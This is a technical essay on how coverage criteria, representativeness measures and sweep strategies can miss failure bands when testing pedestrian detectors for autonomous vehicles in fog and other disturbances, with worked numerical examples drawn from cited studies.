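The least demanding criterion requires each level of each parameter to appear in at least one test. *WM-Cov* (2026), on testing driving software in simulation, gives the formula, which in words is

coverage of a parameter = levels that occur in at least one test / all its levels

For fog at 0, 20, 40 and 60%, four runs, one at each level, give 100% coverage. The same runs can also cover the distances and sun elevations, so the number of runs needed depends only on the parameter with the most levels. But if the detector misses the pedestrian only when 40% fog coincides with a low sun, and the single run at 40% fog has a high sun, the tester reports full coverage and no failure.

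Many testers divide a range into bins instead, and count a bin as covered once any test falls inside it. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports "100% coverage" of the approach angle after more than 1,000 simulated runs reached 8 of 8 bins. If the bins divide a full circle equally, each is 45 degrees wide, and a single run anywhere inside a bin covers it.

The most demanding criterion of this type requires every combination of levels. Suppose the tester of the foggy street now varies six parameters: fog at four levels, and distance, sun elevation, occlusion, coat colour and dirt on the lens at three levels each. Coverage of 100% then requires running all 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 972 combinations. A seventh parameter with three levels would raise this to 2,916. Even running every combination can miss a failure that depends on something nobody listed, such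 as whether the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella.

Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, is a compromise between testing each parameter level at least once and testing every full combination of levels. For t = 2, the tests must include every pair of levels from any two parameters, and for t = 3, every triple from any three. A test set that does this is called a *covering array*. The following table shows a small covering array for three parameters with three levels each. Each cell is one test and gives the share of the pedestrian that a parked van hides.

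| | Sun at 0° | Sun at 15° | Sun at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog 0%** | none | a quarter | half |
| **Fog 20%** | a quarter | half | none |
| **Fog 40%** | half | none | a quarter |

These nine tests include every pairing of fog with sun, fog with occlusion, and sun with occlusion, so pairwise coverage is 100%. They leave out 18 of the 27 combinations of all three parameters. If the detector fails only in 20% fog with the sun at 0° and half the pedestrian hidden, the nine tests will miss this failure, because the only test with that fog and sun hides just a quarter of the pedestrian.

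For the six-parameter example, the numbers are as follows.

| Criterion | Items to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every level | 19 | 4 |
| Every pair of levels | 150 | at least 12 |
| Every triple of levels | 630 | at least 36 |
| Every combination | 972 | 972 |

The 12 comes from combining fog's four levels with the three levels of any other parameter, such as distance, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Each test has one fog level and one distance, so it covers only one of these pairs. For triples, the same reasoning gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. Both numbers are lower limits, and neither is achievable in this example. With 36 tests, each fog level would get nine, and those nine would have to cover all pairs of levels among the other five parameters. Nine tests can do this for at most four three-level parameters. A case-by-case check also rules out 12 tests for the pairs, but 18 are enough,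 which is under 2% of the full 972.

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method in which software builds the covering array from intervals of each parameter, then draws specific values at random within them. The software groups similar values and uses the centre of each group for the final tests. According to the survey, the combinatorial step greatly reduces the number of tests without reducing their ability to find faults. This is true of a failure that occurs whenever two particular levels coincide, since any pairwise set includes that pair, but the half-hidden pedestrian shows that it isn't true in general.

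Coverage also depends on which parameters the tester includes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) covers pairs or triples only for the factors considered influential. A tester who wrongly judges coat colour unimportant and leaves it out can reach 100% coverage without testing a grey coat in fog.

Coverage scores that combine several criteria are harder to interpret. *WM-Cov* uses a weighted sum of the pairwise coverage and a weighted average of the single-parameter coverages. If the two parts count equally, a test set that covers every parameter level and 60% of the pairs scores 80%, and so does one that covers 80% of each. Testers therefore need the separate figures to see what is missing.

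Testing pairs, triples or all combinations of fixed levels leaves the values between those levels untested. A detector that fails only at 10% fog would pass all 972 runs. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues warn in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from the French project PRISSMA, that a coarse grid can miss critical cases that fall between its values, and that a very fine grid takes more computing power than anyone can sustain.

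### Situation coverage

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, define situation coverage as the proportion of all possible situations that a test set has tested. A situation is a starting state plus rules for what can happen next. They contrast situation coverage with scenario coverage, which uses fixed sequences of events, and with requirements coverage, which checks every written requirement. If nobody wrote a requirement for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, a test set can cover all the requirements without testing that maneuver.

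The 2021 review *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* covers 26 publications. Requirements coverage was the most common criterion, used in 12 of them, followed by scenario coverage in 8 and situation coverage in 6.

There are infinitely many possible situations, so testers divide them into a finite number of cells. Hawkins and Alexander simulated a car looking for a target on a small road network. They described each map by the distances from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. Each distance had six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. Full coverage means testing at least one map from every cell. As they point out, this relies on a *uniformity hypothesis*, the assumption that all situations in a cell lead to the same faulty behaviour. If a failure occurs in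 only part of a cell, the tests can miss it even with full coverage.

They then tested whether higher coverage finds more faults. They planted seven faults in the car's software, such as halving the range at which it looks for road markings. One generator produced 20,000 random maps per trial and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The other used the same amount of computing time and ran every random map it produced.

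| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | about 80% | about 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |

More than doubling the coverage gave only a slight advantage. In another series of trials, where coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, coverage accounted for about 17% of the variation in how often the runs found faults (r² = 0.17).

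This is weak evidence against situation coverage, because Hawkins and Alexander selected the faults from a set of 20 for being easy to find. About a third of the runs had an accident even with no planted fault, so some of the faults counted as found were probably false alarms. The coverage-guided maps revealed each of the two faults that affected overtaking in 16 percentage points more of the runs, probably because their longer routes gave the car more chances to overtake. Hawkins and Alexander expect a larger benefit with more mature software, but their results show that a large rise in coverage need not bring a comparable rise in the number of faults found.

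Testers can also use the counts during testing. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a generator that counts how often it has produced each situation and targets the untested ones. Once it has covered them all, it tries to repeat them about equally often.

### York's grids for a degraded camera

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) apply situation coverage directly to perception in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They use it to write requirements for a detector whose camera is worn, dirty or badly mounted.

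The team starts with a list of noise factors, which degrade the camera's image, and keeps those that change the brightness or position of pixels. Experts then give each factor two or three states. For example, a camera is either aligned or misaligned, while a lens scratch can be absent, low or high. The team sorts the factors into five types and builds a grid of all feasible combinations for each type.

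| Type of noise factor | Examples | Factors | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between cameras | Misalignment, impure lens | 5 | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, loose mounting | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, vehicle impact | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | Extreme temperature, low light | 3 | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Windscreen distortion, unstable power supply | 4 | 24 |

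The first grid has three factors with two states each and two factors with three states each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they removed contradictory combinations from all five grids, but only the usage grid has fewer than the full number, with 108 instead of 144. This reduction matches a rule that a vehicle impact always leaves the camera misplaced, which would remove a quarter of the combinations.

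Each row of a grid then becomes part of a requirement. In the team's example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions under all the conditions of row 1, which has no degradation. Row 3 would add a requirement for a lightly scratched lens. Full coverage means that every row has a requirement, which makes it easy to see what performance the manufacturer has promised under each set of conditions.

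The five grids together have 252 rows. Crossing them with one another would give

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 = 80,621,568 combinations

Running these tests at one per second would take more than two and a half years, even without varying the pedestrian, the road or the weather. But if a tester covers each grid separately, no rule requires testing a scratched lens in low light, because scratches fall under usage and light falls under the environment.

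The choice of states poses a more serious problem for finding failures under weak disturbances. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that a "low" scratch could be one that AI perception tolerates and a "high" scratch one that impairs detection. Experts who define the states this way assume in advance that the detector copes with light scratches. They could instead define the states physically, for instance by scratch width, and then test which ones the detector tolerates.

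This position paper contains no test results. Its expert consultation is only illustrative, and the team leaves the choice of which rows to test first to future work. The grids show how to organise requirements, but there is no evidence yet that they help testers find more failures.

### Coverage of recorded driving

Some criteria assess the database of recorded traffic from which testers take their scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues ask whether the database covers the ODD, and whether the scenarios extracted from the recordings cover everything in the recordings.

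For the first question they use *tags*, labels such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and scenario categories such as "a vehicle cuts in". The database should contain at least n scenarios for each combination of tag and category. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage = sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and categories / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

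Suppose there is one category, "pedestrian crosses", with the tags "fog" and "night", and n is 2. With one foggy crossing and five at night, coverage is (1 + 2) / (2 × 2 × 1) = 75%. The minimum in the formula stops the extra night crossings from making up for the missing foggy one. At 100%, every combination of category and tag has at least n examples, but the foggy crossings could all be in dense fog, with none in thin mist.

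de Gelder and colleagues tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. Coverage was 100% for n = 10. The rarest combination occurred 12 times, so coverage fell below 100% once n was greater than 12. None of the 18 tags concerned weather or light, so a developer could not use this result to show that the data cover fog.

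For the second question, de Gelder and colleagues calculate the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten categories. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would have raised the score to 100% without any new recordings. They point out that the two categories "driving on a motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also give 100%, though these categories describe almost nothing of what happened. Software that detects scenarios that did not occur can also raise the score.

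Two further measures concern other road users. The first is the share of relevant vehicles that have a main role in at least one scenario, and the second also accounts for how long they have that role. The first reached 100% only for vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres. With a 15-metre limit, some vehicles two places ahead, for example in traffic jams, had no main role in any scenario.

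The team separates coverage from *completeness*, which concerns missing details. A database can have a scenario for every moment and still lack the path of a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van. They leave a measure of completeness to future work.

Graph-based coverage handles traffic arrangements that are awkward to describe with separate parameters. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each traffic scene as a network whose points are road users, with their lane, position, speed and type, and whose links show who is following, beside or facing whom. They define 18 patterns of two to five road users, such as a car leaving the lane ahead at an intersection, and use software to search for these patterns in larger scenes.

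Full pattern coverage means that each of the 18 patterns occurs in at least one scene. Full node coverage, as Mühlenstädt and Bause appear to use the term, means that every road user belongs to at least one pattern. Over two datasets they measured a node coverage of 62%. Comparing the datasets was more informative. The pattern of a car leaving the lane at an intersection occurred in 8.2% of 17,000 real scenes from American cities, but in only 0.3% of 2,050 scenes that they generated in the driving simulator CARLA. Pattern coverage does not capture this difference, because the pattern occurs in both datasets.

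These graphs don't record weather or image quality, so the foggy street and the same street in clear air produce identical graphs. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to place similar scenes close together, which lets a tester look for real scenes that have no close match in simulation. During training, they slightly altered the speeds and distances in each graph and taught the network to treat the altered copies as the same scene. That makes sense for comparing traffic, but a similar measure for camera images could hide the differences that matter if a detector fails under slight disturbances.

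### Matching how often conditions occur

*Representativeness* compares how often each condition occurs in the tests with how often it occurs in real driving. The criteria so far don't account for these frequencies, although the car will drive in clear air far more often than in dense fog. ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI in road vehicles, lists representativeness among the properties that data should have.

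Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving conditions into categories and compare the two sets of frequencies. One of their measures is the *total variation distance*:

D = ½ × sum over all categories of |share in the tests − share in real driving|

D measures the difference between each category's share of the tests and its share of real driving. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the tests and real driving have no category in common. Suppose real driving is 90% clear, 8% thin mist and 2% dense fog, and the tests are 60% clear, 10% thin mist and 30% dense fog. The differences are 30, 2 and 28 percentage points, and D is half their sum, or 0.3. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both sets of shares with their average and is also 0 if the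 two sets are identical.

The shares in the tests are known exactly, but those in real driving have to be estimated. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore combine the recorded data with a range of prior assumptions and report an interval. Suppose dense fog occurred in 2 of 100 recorded hours, and experts had expected 10%. If the analyst gives the experts' view as much weight as 10 hours of data, the estimate is (1 + 2) / 110, or 2.7%. With a weight of 50 hours, it is (5 + 2) / 150, or 4.7%. With 200 foggy hours out of 10,000, both estimates would be close to 2%, so a wide interval is a sign that more data is needed.

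However, their method for finding the interval needs a correction, because they calculate D only for the lowest and highest weights of the prior and take these results as the limits. Suppose 50% of the tests are in rain, the data show 40 rainy hours in 100, and the experts expected 60%. Weights of 50 and 200 hours give estimates of 46.7% and 53.3%, both 3.3 percentage points from the tests' 50%, but a weight of 100 hours gives 50% and a distance of 0. The upper limit is still right for a given set of expert expectations, so the error can only make the tests look less representative than they might be.

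The match also depends on the categories, and where no standard specifies them, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the boundaries to expert judgement. If "thin mist" is a single category, D is the same whether the tests are spread evenly over it or all use one density. Even a perfectly representative set of 1,000 tests would usually not include a condition that makes up one hour in 10,000. The fitted traffic distributions of Reichenbächer and colleagues avoid fixed categories but would give such a condition equally few tests.

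### Three claims behind one word

When a manufacturer says that its tests "cover" fog, it may be making any of three claims:

- The tests span the input conditions. Levels, combinations, situations and tags all measure this in some form.
- The tests match how often conditions occur. Representativeness measures this.
- The tests would expose the system's failures. None of the criteria above measures this, because it depends on where the detector fails.

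The first two can be true while the third is false. Suppose an engineer divides fog density into four bins and splits 1,000 runs among them in proportion to how often each bin occurs on the road. Within each foggy bin, she uses the densest fog because it seems the hardest case.

| Fog density | Share of driving | Runs | Density used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 80% | 800 | 0% |
| 5 to 20% | 12% | 120 | 20% |
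| 20 to 40% | 6% | 60 | 40% |
| 40 to 60% | 2% | 20 | 60% |

All four bins are covered, and the total variation distance is 0. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians between 8 and 14% fog and works at all other densities. It passes all 1,000 runs. If all fog densities in the second bin are equally common, the detector is unreliable in 40% of that bin, or 4.8% of all driving. A single run at 10% fog would have exposed the failure, even though it would have covered only one of the four bins and matched real driving very badly.

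The engineer would probably have found this failure by drawing densities at random within each bin. But random densities won't reveal the failure if the detector misses only people with umbrellas in that range and her simulator has no umbrellas.

Some researchers have tried to get closer to the third claim by looking inside the network. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units that become active on at least one test input. Régnier and colleagues compare it with counting the branches of an ordinary program and see two main problems. Ordinary programs often have separate code for handling errors, but a network does not, and a correct answer and a wrong one may activate largely the same units. Tools that search for inputs with high neuron coverage also produce many faulty inputs, which people must sort out by hand. Régnier and colleagues conclude that coverage metrics have "limited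 usefulness" in a validation protocol.

### The case for measuring coverage

Testing with a coverage criterion may be much better than testing without one, even if the criterion can't guarantee finding failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles of driving. It also notes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to include enough roundabouts. A tester who keeps a list of road types will at least notice that roundabouts are missing.

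Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, describe situation and combinatorial coverage as "tractable proxies", because computers cannot run as many scenarios as statistics require. This seems fair. ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* is more critical. It says that the industry lacks a credible way to measure the diversity of driving data, so developers have resorted to high mileage and to combining parameter values in simulation. On this view, developers run large combinatorial sweeps partly because nobody knows which conditions matter.

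Writing the list can be useful even before the first test. Hawkins and Alexander argue that analysts who have to name the terrain, weather and other road users will think of cases that the developers overlooked. Testers who write individual tests may make the same wrong assumptions as the programmers. Someone who defines a whole space of situations will also make mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones. Hawkins and Alexander recommend coverage as one guide among several and call relying on it alone to generate tests "very unwise".

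Coverage also lets an auditor look for untested conditions. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* links each test scenario to the region of conditions it covers and to the malfunctions it is meant to reveal, so an auditor can follow the links and ask why a region has no tests. On the foggy street, if the tester reports that the sweep covered 80 of 80 combinations, with fog at 0, 20, 40 and 60%, the auditor can see that nobody tested 10% and ask why. A report that gave only the number of runs, or "fog: 100% covered", would not show that gap.

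## Monotonic failure and what a sweep must do to find its exceptions

If a detector that fails in some fog also fails in all thicker fog, a pass at 20% fog rules out a failure at 10%, so a tester doesn't need to test 10% separately. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) formally defines this property, which it calls monotonic failure.

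### The definition

Pettersen and Zhu add artificial fog, rain or another disturbance to an ordinary image x. The *perturbation strength* i runs from 0, which leaves the image unaltered, to 1, the strongest version. They write φ(x, i) for the altered image and M(x) for the detector's output, which they simplify to one box with one class. Two outputs match, written ≈, if the classes are the same and the boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount. The detector fails at strength i if its outputs for the original and altered images do not match, written M(x) ≉ M(φ(x, i)).

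A detector is monotonic in its failures if two rules hold for every ordinary image x and every i between 0 and 1:

- Upward rule: if M(x) ≁ M(φ(x, i)), then M(x) ≁ M(φ(x, j)) for every j > i.
- Downward rule: if M(x) ≈ M(φ(x, i)), then M(x) ≈ M(φ(x, j)) for every j < i.

Monotonic failure means that a detector that fails at some strength also fails at every greater strength.

The two rules are equivalent for strengths below 1, since each is the contrapositive of the other. For the strengths 0.1 and 0.4, the upward rule forbids only a failure at 0.1 with a pass at 0.4, and the downward rule, starting from the pass at 0.4, forbids the same combination. The rules differ at strength 1 because i must be less than 1, so the downward rule can't start from a pass at 1. A detector that fails from 0.4 up to just below 1 and then passes at 1 breaks only the upward rule, which is therefore the safer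 one to use alone.

Pettersen and Zhu want failure to be monotonic because they could then find a detector's limit with fewer tests, but they say it is "unclear" whether object detectors have this property. A single scene on which a detector fails and then recovers would refute it, and testing any number of scenes without finding such a recovery cannot prove it.

The definition, read strictly, is probably too demanding for any real detector. On the foggy street, a box 13 pixels to the side of the pedestrian's true box has an intersection over union of 0.51 and counts as a match. At 14 pixels, the value is 0.48 and the box counts as a miss. If the box shifts back and forth by that one pixel as the fog thickens, the detector is scored as failing and recovering several times, though the change makes no difference to the car. Recording where a detector recovers and how wide the interval of failure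 was is therefore more useful than recording only whether failure is monotonic.

The definition also compares the detector with itself, so a detector that labels the pedestrian "car" in both clear air and fog never fails by this standard. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, instead defines a classifier's *failure point* on an image as the smallest strength at which its answer differs from the correct class. The examples below also compare with the correct answer, which is better suited to safety testing.

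### A detector that fails in haze

Suppose a detector works on one scene in clear air, fails at strengths from 0.02 to 0.10, works again up to 0.70, and fails above 0.70. Its *failure set* is all the strengths at which it fails. The interval from 0.02 to 0.10 is a *failure band* because the detector works on both sides of it.

With the simple fog filter and the pedestrian 40 metres away, the band covers visibilities from about 5.9 kilometres down to about 1.1 kilometres, which is too clear to count as fog. The limit at 0.70 corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. This detector would therefore miss the pedestrian in haze but detect her in fog thick enough to make most drivers slow down.

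Testers don't usually have such a case in mind. Dünkel and colleagues motivate their benchmark with one model that fails at every level of snow and others that fail only when snow covers much of the object. A model that failed only in light snow would fit neither description.

### Single scenes and averages

Monotonic failure concerns one scene and one path, along which only the strength changes. The pedestrian, the light, the camera and anything the filter generates at random must stay the same. If a rain filter draws new raindrops for each level, a drop may cover the pedestrian's head at strength 0.1 but not at 0.2. The detector will then seem to recover, even if it would have failed at both levels with the first pattern of drops.

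Many test reports give only an average over scenes. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) lists monotonicity among the properties of a robust detector, but means that overall accuracy should fall steadily as video quality falls, without oscillating. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it is compatible with failure bands in most of the individual scenes, as in this invented example:

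| Scene | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| B | found | missed | found | missed | missed |
| C | found | missed | found | missed | missed |
| D | found | found | missed | found | missed |
| E | found | found | missed | missed | missed |
| **Share found** | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| **Scenes missed at least once so far** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

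The share of pedestrians found falls by exactly 20 percentage points at each step, but the detector fails monotonically only in scene E. In the other four scenes, it fails and then recovers.

The last row matters when reporting first failures. If failure were monotonic, the number of scenes missed at a level would equal the number missed at least once up to that level. Here the detector has missed the pedestrian at least once in all five scenes by 0.6, but at 0.6 itself it misses her in only three. Dünkel and colleagues introduce the failure point as the first failure on an image, but describe its distribution over a dataset as the number of images the classifier gets wrong at each strength. These curves differ if the classifier gets some images right again at a higher strength.

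An average can still reveal a reversal. If the tester uses the same scenes at every level and the share found rises from one level to the next, the detector must have recovered in at least one scene. But a failure band that affects few scenes is easy to overlook. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 scenes at levels from 0.02 to 0.10 and finds the pedestrian in every other case. Accuracy falls to 98% inside the band and returns to 100% above it. Because 98% passes a 95% acceptance threshold, an engineer using that threshold would have no reason to investigate the drop.

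### The worst case up to a given strength

Some researchers also call robustness monotonic in a sense that is true of every detector. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines a prototype Airbus network that sorts objects near a taxiing aircraft into aircraft, vehicles, people and nothing. The team used formal verification, software that can prove that no change in a given image's contrast, up to a limit, would make the network give a wrong answer.

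Raising the limit only adds to the set of allowed changes. A change that makes the network fail under a limit of 0.1 is still allowed under a limit of 0.2, so the worst case can stay the same or get worse but never improve. As the limit rises, the result can therefore switch from safe to unsafe at most once.

This makes binary search valid. For the detector with the band, the tester first checks whether the detector fails anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It does, so the tester next checks 0 to 0.25, and the search ends at 0.02. But a single test at 0.5 cannot settle the first check, because the detector works at 0.5. The tester needs a proof about the whole interval.

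Elboher and colleagues checked nine contrast limits on each of 1,145 images, 10,305 cases in all. Binary search let them settle 62% of these without running the verifier. They used the same idea for brightness and noise together, where a staircase-shaped border separates safe combinations from unsafe ones. Following the border takes a number of verifier runs proportional to the number of levels, rather than to the square of that number.

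The worst case contains less information than a full sweep. A limit of 0.02 doesn't show that the detector works between 0.10 and 0.70. Proofs also require a lot of computation. Bosman, Berger and Hoos found that complete verification required so much computation for some networks trained on small photographs and traffic signs that it limited the precision of their results.

### Five ways to test the same detector

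Testers who run single tests can reach very different conclusions about the detector with the band, depending on which strengths they try and when they stop.

| Procedure | Tests | What the tester reports | What the tester misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search between 0 and 1 | 9 | Limit at about 0.70 | The band |
| Five levels from 0.2 to 1.0 | 5 | Works up to 0.6, fails from 0.8 | The band |
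| Downwards from 1 in steps of 0.025, until the first pass | 13 | Works at 0.70 | The band |
| Upwards from 0 in steps of 0.025, until the first failure | 2 | Fails at 0.025 | The recovery |
| All 41 levels from 0 to 1 | 41 | Fails from 0.025 to 0.10 and from 0.725 | Neither |

In binary search, the tester starts with a pass at 0 and a failure at 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that has a pass at its lower end and a failure at its upper end. The detector passes at 0.5, fails at 0.75, and passes at 0.625 and 0.6875. After seven midpoints the limit lies between 0.695 and 0.703, but the tester has tried nothing below 0.5 except the unaltered image. Binary search always converges on a strength where passes change to failures. If there are several, which one the tester finds depends on where the midpoints fall. If the band of failures had run from 0.45 to 0.55, the search would have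 ended at 0.45 and missed the limit at 0.70.

The five-level sweep gives three passes followed by two failures, the pattern expected of a monotonic detector. Testing more scenes of the same kind at the same levels would only make the tester more confident that the detector is monotonic.

Testing from the highest strength downwards can make sense if a tester expects failures there and wants to know where they stop. The detector fails all twelve tests from 1.0 down to 0.725, then passes at 0.70. A tester who stops there is assuming that the detector also passes at every lower strength.

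Pettersen and Zhu test upwards in steps of 0.025 and stop at the first failure. This suits their purpose, which is to find the *first-failure strength*, the lowest tested strength at which the detector fails. That number is correct, within the limits of the spacing, even if failure is not monotonic. But it does not distinguish this detector from one that fails at every strength from 0.02 upwards. A developer would probably retrain the first on hazy images and give up on using the second in fog. Pettersen and Zhu had already generated the images for all 41 levels, so continuing past the first failure would have required only more runs of the detectors.

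Setting the ODD limit too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. A manufacturer who sets it at 0.70 puts a car on the road that misses people in haze. A limit just below the first failure at 0.025 would keep the car out of nearly all fog, which is wasteful but fairly safe.

### How fine the levels must be

Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, examine the step in which testers turn parameter ranges into discrete values. For a single parameter, simple geometry gives the chance of hitting a band. Let w be the width of the band and h the spacing between levels. If the band lies inside the tested range, then

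chance of hitting the band = 1 if w ≥ h, and w/h if w < h

The second case assumes that the band is equally likely to lie anywhere relative to the levels. In the example, w is 0.08. With a spacing of 0.025, at least three levels fall inside the band wherever it lies, and here four do. With a spacing of 0.2, the chance that a level falls inside it is 0.08/0.2, or 40%. Fourteen evenly spaced levels, including 0 and 1, are enough to hit any band of this width.

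The 40% reflects uncertainty about where the band is, so repeating the same five levels on the same scene does not improve it, but moving the levels does. A tester could draw a random number u between 0 and 0.2 for each scene and test at u, u + 0.2, u + 0.4, u + 0.6 and u + 0.8. If 200 of 1,000 scenes have the band from 0.02 to 0.10, the fixed levels reveal none of them, while the shifted levels should reveal about 80 with the same number of tests. The tester still wouldn't know about the other 120, but would know that the detector has a problem in haze.

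A coarse set of levels can also give a misleading average. *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as the share of the range over which a network's accuracy stays above a threshold. In one illustration, accuracy rises and falls several times, but all ten evenly spaced levels fall where it is above the threshold. Counting levels therefore gives a robustness of 100%, though the true value is far lower.

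### Several parameters at once

A failure that depends on several parameters fills a region instead of an interval. Suppose there are d parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the region contains a ball of radius r. On a cubic grid with spacing h, the points furthest from any test lie at the centres of the small cubes between tests. Their distance to the nearest test is half the diagonal of a cube, or h√d/2. The grid is therefore certain to hit the ball if

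r ≥ h√d/2

For d = 5 and r = 0.05, the spacing can be at most 0.0447. Dividing each parameter's range into 23 equal intervals and testing at their midpoints is enough, and gives a grid of 23⁵ = 6,436,343 points. Testing all of them at one per second would take 74 days.

Tests can instead be chosen at random. If a failure region fills a share p of the space, n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A five-dimensional ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of 8π²r⁵/15, or about 0.0000016, so hitting it with 95% probability takes about 1.8 million random tests. The table below compares the two methods for other numbers of parameters, with the ball wholly inside the tested space.

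| Parameters | Grid, certain to hit | Random, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 225 | 380 |
| 3 | 5,832 | about 5,700 |
| 4 | 160,000 | about 97,000 |
| 5 | about 6.4 million | about 1.8 million |

A grid needs fewer tests than random sampling for one or two parameters, but more from about three. The 95% applies to one particular ball, and it takes many more random tests to be 95% sure that no ball of this size, anywhere in the space, has escaped every test. For a single parameter and bands of width 0.08, 36 random tests give a 95% chance of hitting a given band, but about 91 are needed for a 95% chance of leaving no gap where such a band would fit. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), on checking learned models against the systems they imitate, gives a general formula for the number of random samples that leaves no such gaps, which includes the logarithm of the number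 of separate places where a gap could be.

If failures take up a larger share of the space, random testing needs few tests to find one, whatever the number of parameters. For p = 1%, 299 tests are enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This holds whether the failures form one region or thousands of tiny ones.

A run of 299 passes does not show that a detector is safe. If failures fill 0.5% of the space, the tester has a 22% chance of seeing none of them, and if they fill 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The share of the space that fails also depends on how the tester sampled it. If the samples follow the frequencies of real driving, 0.5% is about seven minutes in every 24 hours on the road, but if they are spread evenly over the parameter ranges, it may be far more or far less.

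*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) discusses a similar difference in predicting which states a system can reach. Many sampling methods for this task guarantee a low probability of error, which is weaker than a limit on the *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from any point in one of two sets to the nearest point in the other. Similarly, a detector with a low probability of failure may still have its failures concentrated in a band that a car could drive through for an hour.

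### When passing tests also clear the gaps

Passing tests can rule out failures between them if there is a limit on how fast the detector's score can change. Let g(s) be the detector's confidence in the pedestrian's box at strength s, with a cut-off of 0.5. The score satisfies a *Lipschitz condition* if there is a number L such that, for any two strengths s and t,

|g(s) − g(t)| ≤ L × |s − t|

With L = 4, for example, the score can change by at most 0.4 when the strength changes by 0.1.

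Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *ModelGuard*, use this condition to check whether a model could have produced a set of recorded data. Each sample that is clearly inconsistent with the data rules out a neighbourhood around it, and they add up how much of the parameter space they have ruled out. The same reasoning works for a detector. If its score exceeds the cut-off by a margin m, it cannot reach the cut-off within a distance of m/L. Two neighbouring levels with scores a and b, a distance h apart, clear the whole gap between them if

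(a + b)/2 − Lh/2 > cut-off

The left-hand side is the lowest score the detector could have anywhere in the gap, because the same limit on how fast the score can change applies both as it falls from one end and as it climbs back to its value at the other.

Suppose the detector with the band scores 0.9 on the unaltered image. Its score has to drop by 0.4 before strength 0.02, so L must be at least 20. If L is exactly 20, each test that scores 0.9 rules out failures within 0.02 on either side. The unaltered image and the passes at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 together rule out failures in 14% of the range. A tester who knew L would therefore see that the five-level sweep had not ruled out failures in most of the range, including the band. With a spacing of 0.025, two neighbouring scores of 0.9 rule out a failure between them, because the score cannot fall below 0.65 there. Failures may still be possible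 in the gaps next to a failed test, since scores near the cut-off have little margin.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the same advantage for control systems. If the Lipschitz constant is known, a finite number of samples can guarantee that there are no violations, though only at a given confidence level if the samples are random. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* gives a version for a learned model that imitates a real system. If the two differ by at most ε at every tested point, and every other point lies within ρ of a tested one, they differ by at most ε + 2Lρ anywhere. The factor of 2 arises because the model and the system can both change over the distance ρ, while a detector's cut-off stays fixed.

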